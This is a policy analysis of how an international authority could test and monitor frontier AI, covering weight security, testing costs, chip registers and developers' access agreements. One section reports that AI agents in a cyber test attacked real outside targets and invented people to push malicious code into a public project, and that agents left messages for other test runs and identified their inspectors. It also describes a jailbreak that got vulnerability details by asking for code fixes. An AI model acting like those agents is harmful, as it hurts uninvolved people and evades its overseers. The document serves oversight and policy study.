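A matching fingerprint proves little about behaviour, because a model with the same weights can act quite differently with new instructions, more tools, weaker filters or more computing time per answer. A match also cannot rule out a more capable model on servers missing from the list, perhaps one that only the company's own staff use. A mismatch is ambiguous too. Compressing the weights to make a model cheaper to run changes the fingerprint completely but the behaviour only slightly, and fine-tuning that removes the model's protections changes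 the fingerprint just as much. Developers update their models often, so the authority would see frequent mismatches and would need a rule for which changes call for a new test.

### What it would take to guard a copy

Holding the weights gives the authority the most independence. It can run any tests it chooses, keep its questions secret from the developer and continue testing even after a dispute. It also becomes responsible for protecting the weights.

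Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine hacking operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

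An authority that held several companies' weights would need level 5 security. A single break-in could yield all of those weights, so the strongest intelligence services would have strong reason to target it. Some of those services would belong to member states, which also nominate the authority's staff. The RAND team thought level 5 was not yet achievable without help from national security agencies. An international body would have to get that help from one or two governments, and other members might then suspect that those governments could read everything the authority held.

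A second copy of a model's weights also adds to the risk of theft. Suppose that five developers each face a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, and the authority protects its copies equally well. Each company's risk roughly doubles, and a single theft at the authority takes all five models. An authority that held weights from the start would therefore take on its hardest security problem before it had any record of keeping secrets. It could instead do most of its early work on developers' machines and in enclaves, and keep copies only of models whose weights are already public.

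### The laboratory as a source of accidents

A laboratory can do harm even if nobody breaks into it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a system that was running a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on practice networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

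In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on someone being alert.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had also had the developers' cyber filters switched off to see the models' full ability. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route, although this does not explain every case. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it three days later, because the test itself was not being monitored. Once alerted, AISI stopped every run within an hour. It cannot yet say how far the agents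 believed that their targets were real.

An agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later runs found and used them. Runs that evaluators treat as separate can therefore affect one another, which compromises both the statistics and the security of the tests. This matters particularly for a body that would test several companies' models side by side. Agents can also learn about their inspectors. AISI's *Blog* describes an earlier experiment in which an agent inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

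AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. An international laboratory would need both in place by its first test. It would also need a way to compensate outsiders it harms, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter on containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should cut them off from outside networks by default. An international body should set standards for methods of safely allowing more access and keep a record of containment failures. Organisations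 should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

The recommendation covers testers, so it would apply to the authority's own laboratory. AISI opened the network to match what a capable human attacker could do, so cutting it off would make tests less realistic. A simulated internet may restore some of that realism, since AISI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra found unsanctioned attacks in simulations, where there were no real victims.

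Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he has argued the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) quotes them calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If LeCun is right, the case for containment standards gets stronger, because standards can prevent engineering failures. Independence is a harder problem, because an authority that both runs a laboratory and keeps the registry would be recording its own accidents. Someone else should investigate those.

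### What inspection gives away

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks uses the episode to argue that each gain in assurance about AI may also expose secrets. Inspectors who check the size of a training run might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. Even bare confirmations that a company is complying could, over time, reveal the pace of its experiments. A rival can also keep today's data and extract more from it later as analysis improves. The article proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side verify what inspectors collected and kept. It concedes that whether this can work against a determined state is conjecture.

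The objection is strongest for limits on training, where the inspector needs to see the whole industrial operation. Testing a finished model can reveal less, because an enclave could release a single fact, such as whether a score passed a threshold, and destroy the rest. That output would protect secrets best, but it would also be the hardest to check, because a yes or no would hide choices such as how to score cheating, which mattered a great deal in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

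Keeping the full run records sealed at the developer's site would ease the conflict, much as chemical inspectors leave part of a sample behind. The parties would need to agree beforehand on who can order the seal broken and on what evidence, since a developer with a bad result to hide would not agree afterwards.

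## How much computing power the authority needs

The authority needs a lot of computing power to test models, but very little to monitor how companies use their own chips. Monitoring instead requires records, sensors and people inside data centres. The authority could not learn about a company's training run just by owning many chips itself, so it has to plan for the two needs separately.

### What a round of tests costs

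The cost of testing is roughly

*models × tasks × repeated runs × cost per run, plus fine-tuning and secure hosting.*

The cost per run depends mainly on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the evaluator lets the model read and write before stopping it.

A mathematics test shows how much that limit matters. It consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each model gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. Testing one model therefore costs at most $20,400 (68 × $300). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Each of those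 three solutions cost between $363 and $1,384, so an evaluator who kept to the $300 limit would have recorded all three problems as beyond the model.

The result was also soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Tests of hacking skill can be cheaper. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran 71 hacking tasks five times each with the same limit. At AISI's average price, those 355 runs would cost about $3,550 per model.

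Longer tests cost more per run. AISI also has models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, and it gives the leading models ten runs each of up to 100 million tokens. The blog post *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), which takes its figures from an AISI paper, reports that the best run by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took ten hours. Ten such runs would cost about $800, or about $4,000 for the same number of tokens with Anthropic's Mythos, which Bowley says costs five times as much per token.

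An authority short of money will be tempted to lower the token limit. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could put it above a danger threshold. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tried on the hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models tend to gain most from large budgets, so a fixed limit will understate each generation's abilities by more than the last.

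Extra tokens don't always help much. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, nearly doubling the usual token limit on a software engineering test added 0.3 percentage points, while a tenfold increase on a research mathematics test added about 12. The authority can find where scores level off in each subject and spend accordingly. It should also report results at several budgets to show what users with different resources, from a casual criminal to a state, could get from a model.

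Fine-tuning may add little cost by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that removed an older OpenAI model's protections with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The expense comes from repeating the tests on the altered model. Testing the product with its protections on requires another round, so a thorough assessment could cost about three times as much as a single round.

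### A fixed budget against rising prices

These sums look modest but are growing fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of three to 18 a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Suppose the authority tests 20 models a year and runs each model five times on each of 400 tasks, at $25 a run. That makes 40,000 runs a year and costs $1 million. Also suppose that governments then fix the annual testing budget at that amount for five years.

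| Year | Cost of the full programme if prices triple each year | Runs that $1 million buys if prices triple | Runs that $1 million buys if prices rise 18-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | $3 million | 13,333 | 2,222 |
| 3 | $9 million | 4,444 | 123 |
| 4 | $27 million | 1,481 | 7 |
| 5 | $81 million | 494 | Less than one |

The 18-fold rate cannot last, since the programme would cost about $105 billion in the fifth year. Even the lower rate leaves about 25 runs per model, enough for one attempt at one in every 16 tasks. Letting the authority spend the whole $5 million as it likes would help only until early in the third year, when the money would run out.

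In the same study, however, the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Checking whether a small, cheap model has caught up with last year's dangerous one should therefore get cheaper, and the authority can save its money for the newest models. It could also run short tests on every task and long tests only where the model shows promise. AISI suggests that evaluators may need ways to predict the results of long runs from short ones. These would save far more if they proved reliable.

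Governments could avoid much of the problem by promising a quantity of testing instead of a sum of money. A rule that every frontier model gets 2,000 runs at a stated token limit would provide the same amount of testing even when prices rise. Someone would still have to pay, and a developer that chooses to build a more expensive model is an obvious candidate.

### Where the computing power comes from

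Owning chips would not make the authority fully independent of developers, because it could not run a closed model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. If a developer handed over a two-terabyte model, just loading it would take about 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| Source | Who can switch it off | Who can see the tests | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
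| The authority's own cluster | The host government, through the law or the power supply; chip exporters can refuse replacements | The authority's staff, and anyone who breaks in | Models with public weights, practice networks, scoring |
| Rented cloud | The cloud company and the government whose law binds it | The cloud company, unless the tests run in a secure enclave | Short peaks in demand |
| A national supercomputer | The host government or the centre's managers, who can also make the authority wait | The centre's administrators, and perhaps the host's security services | Research that isn't urgent |
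| Credits from a developer | The developer and its home government | The developer, unless the tests run in a secure enclave | Closed models |

Renting would not spread the risk widely. Only 30 countries have public cloud sites with the graphics chips that AI uses, and the United States and China have 49 of the 101 sites, according to figures Gomes cites. The United States also has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of these chips. Some of the large cloud companies also develop frontier models, so the authority might rent from a company it was inspecting.

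An owned cluster would also sit idle for much of the year, because demand would peak when a new model arrived and then drop until the next one. Finishing 2,000 ten-hour runs within a week, for example, would mean running about 120 at once. Renting suits such uneven demand better.

Credits from the developer look like the most compromised source of computing power, since the company under test would be paying for the test. They may be unavoidable for a closed model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could interfere no matter who paid. The larger danger is that the developer gives too few credits, which lowers the token limit and makes the model look safer. To address this, a treaty could fix the number of runs and the tokens per run, and have the developer cover the cost.

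The authority's best mix of computing power is probably a small cluster of its own, cloud contracts in at least two jurisdictions, and a right to a set amount of testing on each developer's machines. The cluster would mostly run the practice networks, hold the secret questions and score the answers. National supercomputers would be useful for research, but the authority shouldn't depend on them when it has a launch date to meet, because it might have to wait for time on them.

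### Following the chips

Governments can observe frontier training because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a short supply chain. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology. To give the agency leverage, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with its standards, much as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow nuclear exports only to states that accept inspection.

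This would penalize those who refuse inspection, which the September appeal does not do. But the chip supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States and Japan did not sign the appeal, and an authority without them could not withhold many chips from anyone. Belfield thinks the most likely agency would consist of American allies and exclude China, so it would not be able to monitor a large part of frontier training.

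The most detailed monitoring rules come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits:

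- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval beforehand from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see the training code and data.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.
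- Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and register them. They then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, working at half their top speed, take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level that needs approval, and two years to perform 10^24, the level that is banned. A hidden cluster below the limit could therefore carry out training that needs approval, but would take years to reach the banned level.

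The draft is far stricter than what the September signatories asked for. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would forbid a successor of the same size. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, calls its thresholds guesses that need further study. An authority that wanted to supervise frontier training could keep the monitoring duties but apply them at a higher threshold, such as the 10^26 operations that Belfield describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

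### What inspectors need, and what they cannot yet buy

A chip register is mostly a database. Each chip gets a unique number, and makers, sellers and owners report when it changes hands. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start with. Auditors visit a random sample of sites to check that the listed chips are there. The register's weakness is chips sold before it opened, which governments would have to trace through sales records and searches.

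Response times could help inspectors verify where future chips are. An inspector's server would send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The method fails if someone can copy the key out of the chip and reply from a different machine.

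Data-centre declarations list each site, its chips and how they are connected. Inspectors can compare a declaration with satellite images and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Workload checks test whether the chips are running the jobs the operator declared. Inspectors compare the declarations with readings of power, heat and network traffic. Training with 2025 methods needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables between the chips can make such training impractical. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. Rerunning jobs is the only part of monitoring that needs much computing power, and the operator's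 own chips could supply it while inspectors watch. It also requires the code and data, which companies guard closely.

Cameras, seals and meters already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. No chip can yet report its own use reliably when a state is trying to deceive inspectors. Relying on a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues say such chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since then. Installing the chips would take longer. Until then, their draft requires either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off.

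An authority could therefore open a register and collect declarations early, but remote monitoring would have to wait. How hard the work was would depend largely on the threshold the authority chose. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, performing 10^26 operations within a year takes about 3,200 H100s, and a cluster of that size is much easier to find than one of 17 H100s.

### Cheaper training and other ways round

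The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes a year to train on 3,200 H100s could be trained in the same time on 13, and no inspectorate could find every cluster of that size.

In response, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient training, which they admit is normally a bad idea. This would require an authority to police what scientists study and publish, a much larger power than the right to inspect a data centre. A more modest approach is to monitor the largest training runs. Large developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements and have more chips, so the most dangerous abilities should usually appear in those runs first. Monitoring them would give governments a warning, perhaps of a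 few years, before the same abilities became cheap to develop, but it could not stop those abilities from spreading.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Gomes reports that in 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At MIRI's price for an H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 of them, enough to perform 10^26 operations within a year if one buyer had connected them all. One large hidden cluster matters more to an inspector than the percentage of chips smuggled, so smuggling is a concern even if it is small relative to the whole market, as Belfield believes.

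Gomes also objects that thresholds based on training compute miss the small models that people download and alter. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that no register would record it. The objection is right, but it mainly shows that chip monitoring cannot replace testing. An authority could test models with public weights on its own cluster and warn governments about the risks it finds.

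The use of finished models may be the hardest activity to police. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing ones are doing nothing dangerous. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this difficulty to matter much to their plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eleven months later were taking a test, so a limit on training would not have stopped them, and an inspector checking only for unauthorised training would have found no violation.

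## Voluntary access agreements and the home government

Developers have voluntarily agreed to most outside tests of unreleased frontier models. Such an agreement can take only weeks to arrange and can give evaluators deep access. But the developer can withdraw, and its home government can stop it from honoring the agreement. In 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to American models once by order and once, according to several news reports, by request.

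### The agreements with government institutes

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. That November it published its first results, from a test of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet run jointly with its British counterpart. The model completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got answers that the model's protections should have blocked.

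The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is AISI. Their access is still voluntary, and the developer controls the most important terms. "Before and after release" does not specify how many days, so a developer can comply by handing over a finished model shortly before launch. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The developer also decides which models to submit. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A range need not include every model, so a missing test doesn't breach anything.

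The depth of access varies by project and can be considerable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built before attacking the released version. CAISI found two security holes that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is OpenAI's own account, but few companies would falsely report that a government team broke their product.

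Publication of test results depends on governments as well as companies. *AI #172*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the US government told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations. An international body that had planned to rely on those evaluations would have lost them even if no developer had withdrawn its cooperation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), which goes much further than a test before each launch. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) during and after training. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

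The companies then tried to keep significant control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

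Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

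Sharing architecture details is banned because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The company therefore decides when a risk is serious enough for the evaluators to see the evidence.

Anthropic offers outside evaluators three tiers of terms, and METR has the best, the third. Evaluators in the second tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is under first-tier terms for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings therefore doesn't cover the outside review of one of the most dangerous subjects.

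OpenAI followed on 16 November with *OpenAI's Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their assignments:

- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.
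- METR runs two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, they will spend about 500 working days there, compared with at most 18 for METR's August investigation. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited Apollo's work.

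In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The approval rule is the most damaging of these limits because an unapproved employee with a complaint about management cannot discuss it with Apollo without management knowing.

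Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but rightly concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. A narrow assignment can still be productive, because six people may find more with four precise questions than with an open brief. But it won't reveal a problem that neither OpenAI nor the assessor thought to include in the scope.

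| Term | CAISI and AISI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those the developer submits | Finished models and the training process | Selected models, some unreleased |
| Timing | Before and after release, with no fixed notice | Continuing | Four months |
| Depth | Varies by project | Close to that of internal risk staff, without architecture | Training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff |
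| Publication | The institute, if its government allows it | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo, which may also describe the limits on its work |
| What could end it | Either side's decision, or the home government's | The same | The same, or the end of the pilot |

### The outside auditor and Amodei's proposed law

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an embedded evaluator such as METR can ask whether those procedures would catch a misbehaving model.

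According to IT Pro, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its safety controls and says the November programme supports that commitment. If four assessors working within agreed scopes are enough to meet it, the accord requires fairly little. The accord is also a deal between American companies and their own president, so an international authority would need a separate arrangement to see an auditor's findings.

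By the end of November the head of the company with the most generous terms was asking for compulsion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes legislation built on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
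2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators employee-like access.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except on safety work.
5. Regulators could halt models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

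Amodei concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. Voluntary rules also tend to be weaker, as his own company shows. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, drawing on Reuters' coverage. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

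Some critics of the proposal want more restraint. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but doubts that the tests will have consequences, and he expects a company acting in bad faith could game a required risk report.

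Such a law would give American agencies, and any evaluators it licensed, a right to enter. AISI and the international authority would still depend on voluntary access unless Congress included them in the law.

### The June order

The White House imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:23 pm on a Friday in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* gives a detailed account that is hostile to the decision. The administration said it acted because Amazon had told it about a jailbreak, a way around a model's protections. Officials telephoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. They complained that he did not take the matter seriously enough.

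The jailbreak consisted of giving Fable some code and asking for a fix. Fable refused direct requests to hack a server, but it would repair security flaws, and anyone who read the repair could work out the flaw and exploit it in unpatched systems. Mowshowitz says that two models already on the market, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same flaws in the demonstration. He also argues that Anthropic could not comply with the demand to "fix" the jailbreak, because a model that can write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. This seems right, though a government could still want a delay while defenders patched their systems.

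The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not screen them out, so it took both models offline for everyone. Its staff flew to Washington for talks on the Monday. A week after the order, the administration was still demanding the fix. The shutdown lasted 18 days.

The order was not an isolated event, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also reached the public late. According to press reports quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, said in July that Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime, even as the White House was using emergency powers to hold back the most advanced models. In August ARI (2026), an American group that lobbies for AI regulation, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A licensing regime would at least have published its criteria.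 Without published criteria, nobody planning an inspection can predict whether the model will still be available when the inspectors arrive.

### The September request

The evidence for some parts of the September episode is stronger than for others. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Nobody published the request, but three sources, including an official from each government, are fairly good evidence that it was made.

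The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, Mint reported, citing Politico. The senior official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The Greek news site Enikos wrote that the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the best-resourced government testers in the world and displeasing the White House.

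Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. In his letter to Parliament, De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have the model and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but the other coverage identifies only the Mythos 5.1 refusal.

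Nobody has publicly proved that the request caused Anthropic's refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the causal link as fact, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic seemed to have gone along with the request. The wording of Anthropic's announcement fits that explanation well. It also fits a commercial decision to start with American customers, though the promise to coordinate with Washington makes that less likely.

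The only source for how the episode ended is the Telegraph, which reported on Sunday 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Rozen relayed the story for Reuters but got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespersons, OpenAI or Anthropic. The explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change also comes from the Telegraph. The reversal is plausible, but a company that wanted to rely on it would have had only a press report as evidence for its lawyers.

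Officials framed the request as a question of order, with the Americans going first and the British later. That order can amount to refusing the British access before launch. If a developer allows two weeks for pre-launch testing and the American review takes both, AISI receives the model only after its public release.

### An inspectorate made up of foreigners

Britain is a close ally, and its institute had three years of good relations with the developers. The institute still lost access for weeks, and there was no public document it could contest. An authority whose members might include China or Russia should expect worse treatment.

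Suppose the authority employs 200 technical staff, 20 of them American, and is testing an American model when Washington issues another order like the one in June. The other 180 would have to stop. The 20 Americans could continue if the developer trusted the authority's list of nationalities, which would solve the problem that made Anthropic switch everything off. But if the order also covered the model's outputs, they could not show their transcripts to non-American colleagues, and the authority's director might have to sign a finding without seeing the evidence.

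Moving the work elsewhere offers limited help. Inspectors at the developer's offices would have to leave. Sealed computing environments protect the weights, but the June order also cut off ordinary customers, who could send questions but never see the weights. An evaluator sending encrypted questions would be in the same position. A copy in the authority's own laboratory would keep running, though American export rules can apply to American technology abroad.

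An all-American team inspecting American models would satisfy Washington but defeat the purpose of an international body, which other governments want so that they do not have to depend on an American assurance. Solving this problem would require a commitment from the home government, such as a treaty clause exempting the authority's inspectors from export controls.

### Beijing and the Chinese developers

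The agreements described so far involve American developers. Some Chinese developers publish their weights, so the authority could test those models on its own machines without anyone's consent. But it would get them only when they were released, and would learn nothing about models a company was still training or using in-house.

Inspection inside Chinese companies would need Beijing's permission, and Beijing would presumably want something in return. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China ban recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) and that the United States, in exchange, give China access to computer chips on equal terms. LawAI accepts that Chinese systems might then catch up or take the lead, but argues that any deal probably requires parity, since neither country would let the other get far ahead.

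Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but while "holding the line on export controls". The disagreement is over whether Beijing would accept limits without getting the chips. If LawAI is right that it would not, Amodei's third step cannot succeed while the controls remain. If chip controls could keep China well behind for years, Washington has less reason to offer the chip access LawAI thinks is needed, and Beijing has even less reason to admit foreign inspectors. So far the two governments have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Each side would choose what to report, and the hotline would not allow anyone to examine a model.

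Any exchange of inspectors would also have to be roughly equal. The Chinese government would probably not keep its laboratories open to Americans after the US government had ordered Chinese staff out of Anthropic's laboratories.

### When a voluntary agreement is worth having

Voluntary access is fast. Anthropic had six evaluators in place within 33 days of Amodei's pledge, sooner than any treaty could have managed. It also brings help that is hard to compel. A law can make a company hand over documents, but engineers who regard an evaluator as a colleague will also mention documents that nobody thought to request. Developers benefit too, as when CAISI found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testing had missed.

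In *send them in*, Anton Leicht calls for permanent, government-backed oversight of this kind, with a few outsiders reading the company's Slack, looking through logs and requesting conversations with executives. He argues that the dangerous decisions are often about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. That is a reason to embed evaluators rather than rely on agreements that begin when a developer submits a finished model.

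Several of the failures come from weak drafting. An agreement can specify 30 working days with each model instead of letting the developer decide how much notice to give. It can cover every model above a stated capability, including those in internal use, so that a company cannot leave out an awkward one. Publication is also negotiable, since Anthropic became more open during its talks with evaluators, according to Reuters. The selection of evaluators is harder to fix, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. The authority could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators from its own list. Developers' payments to evaluators raise a similar concern.

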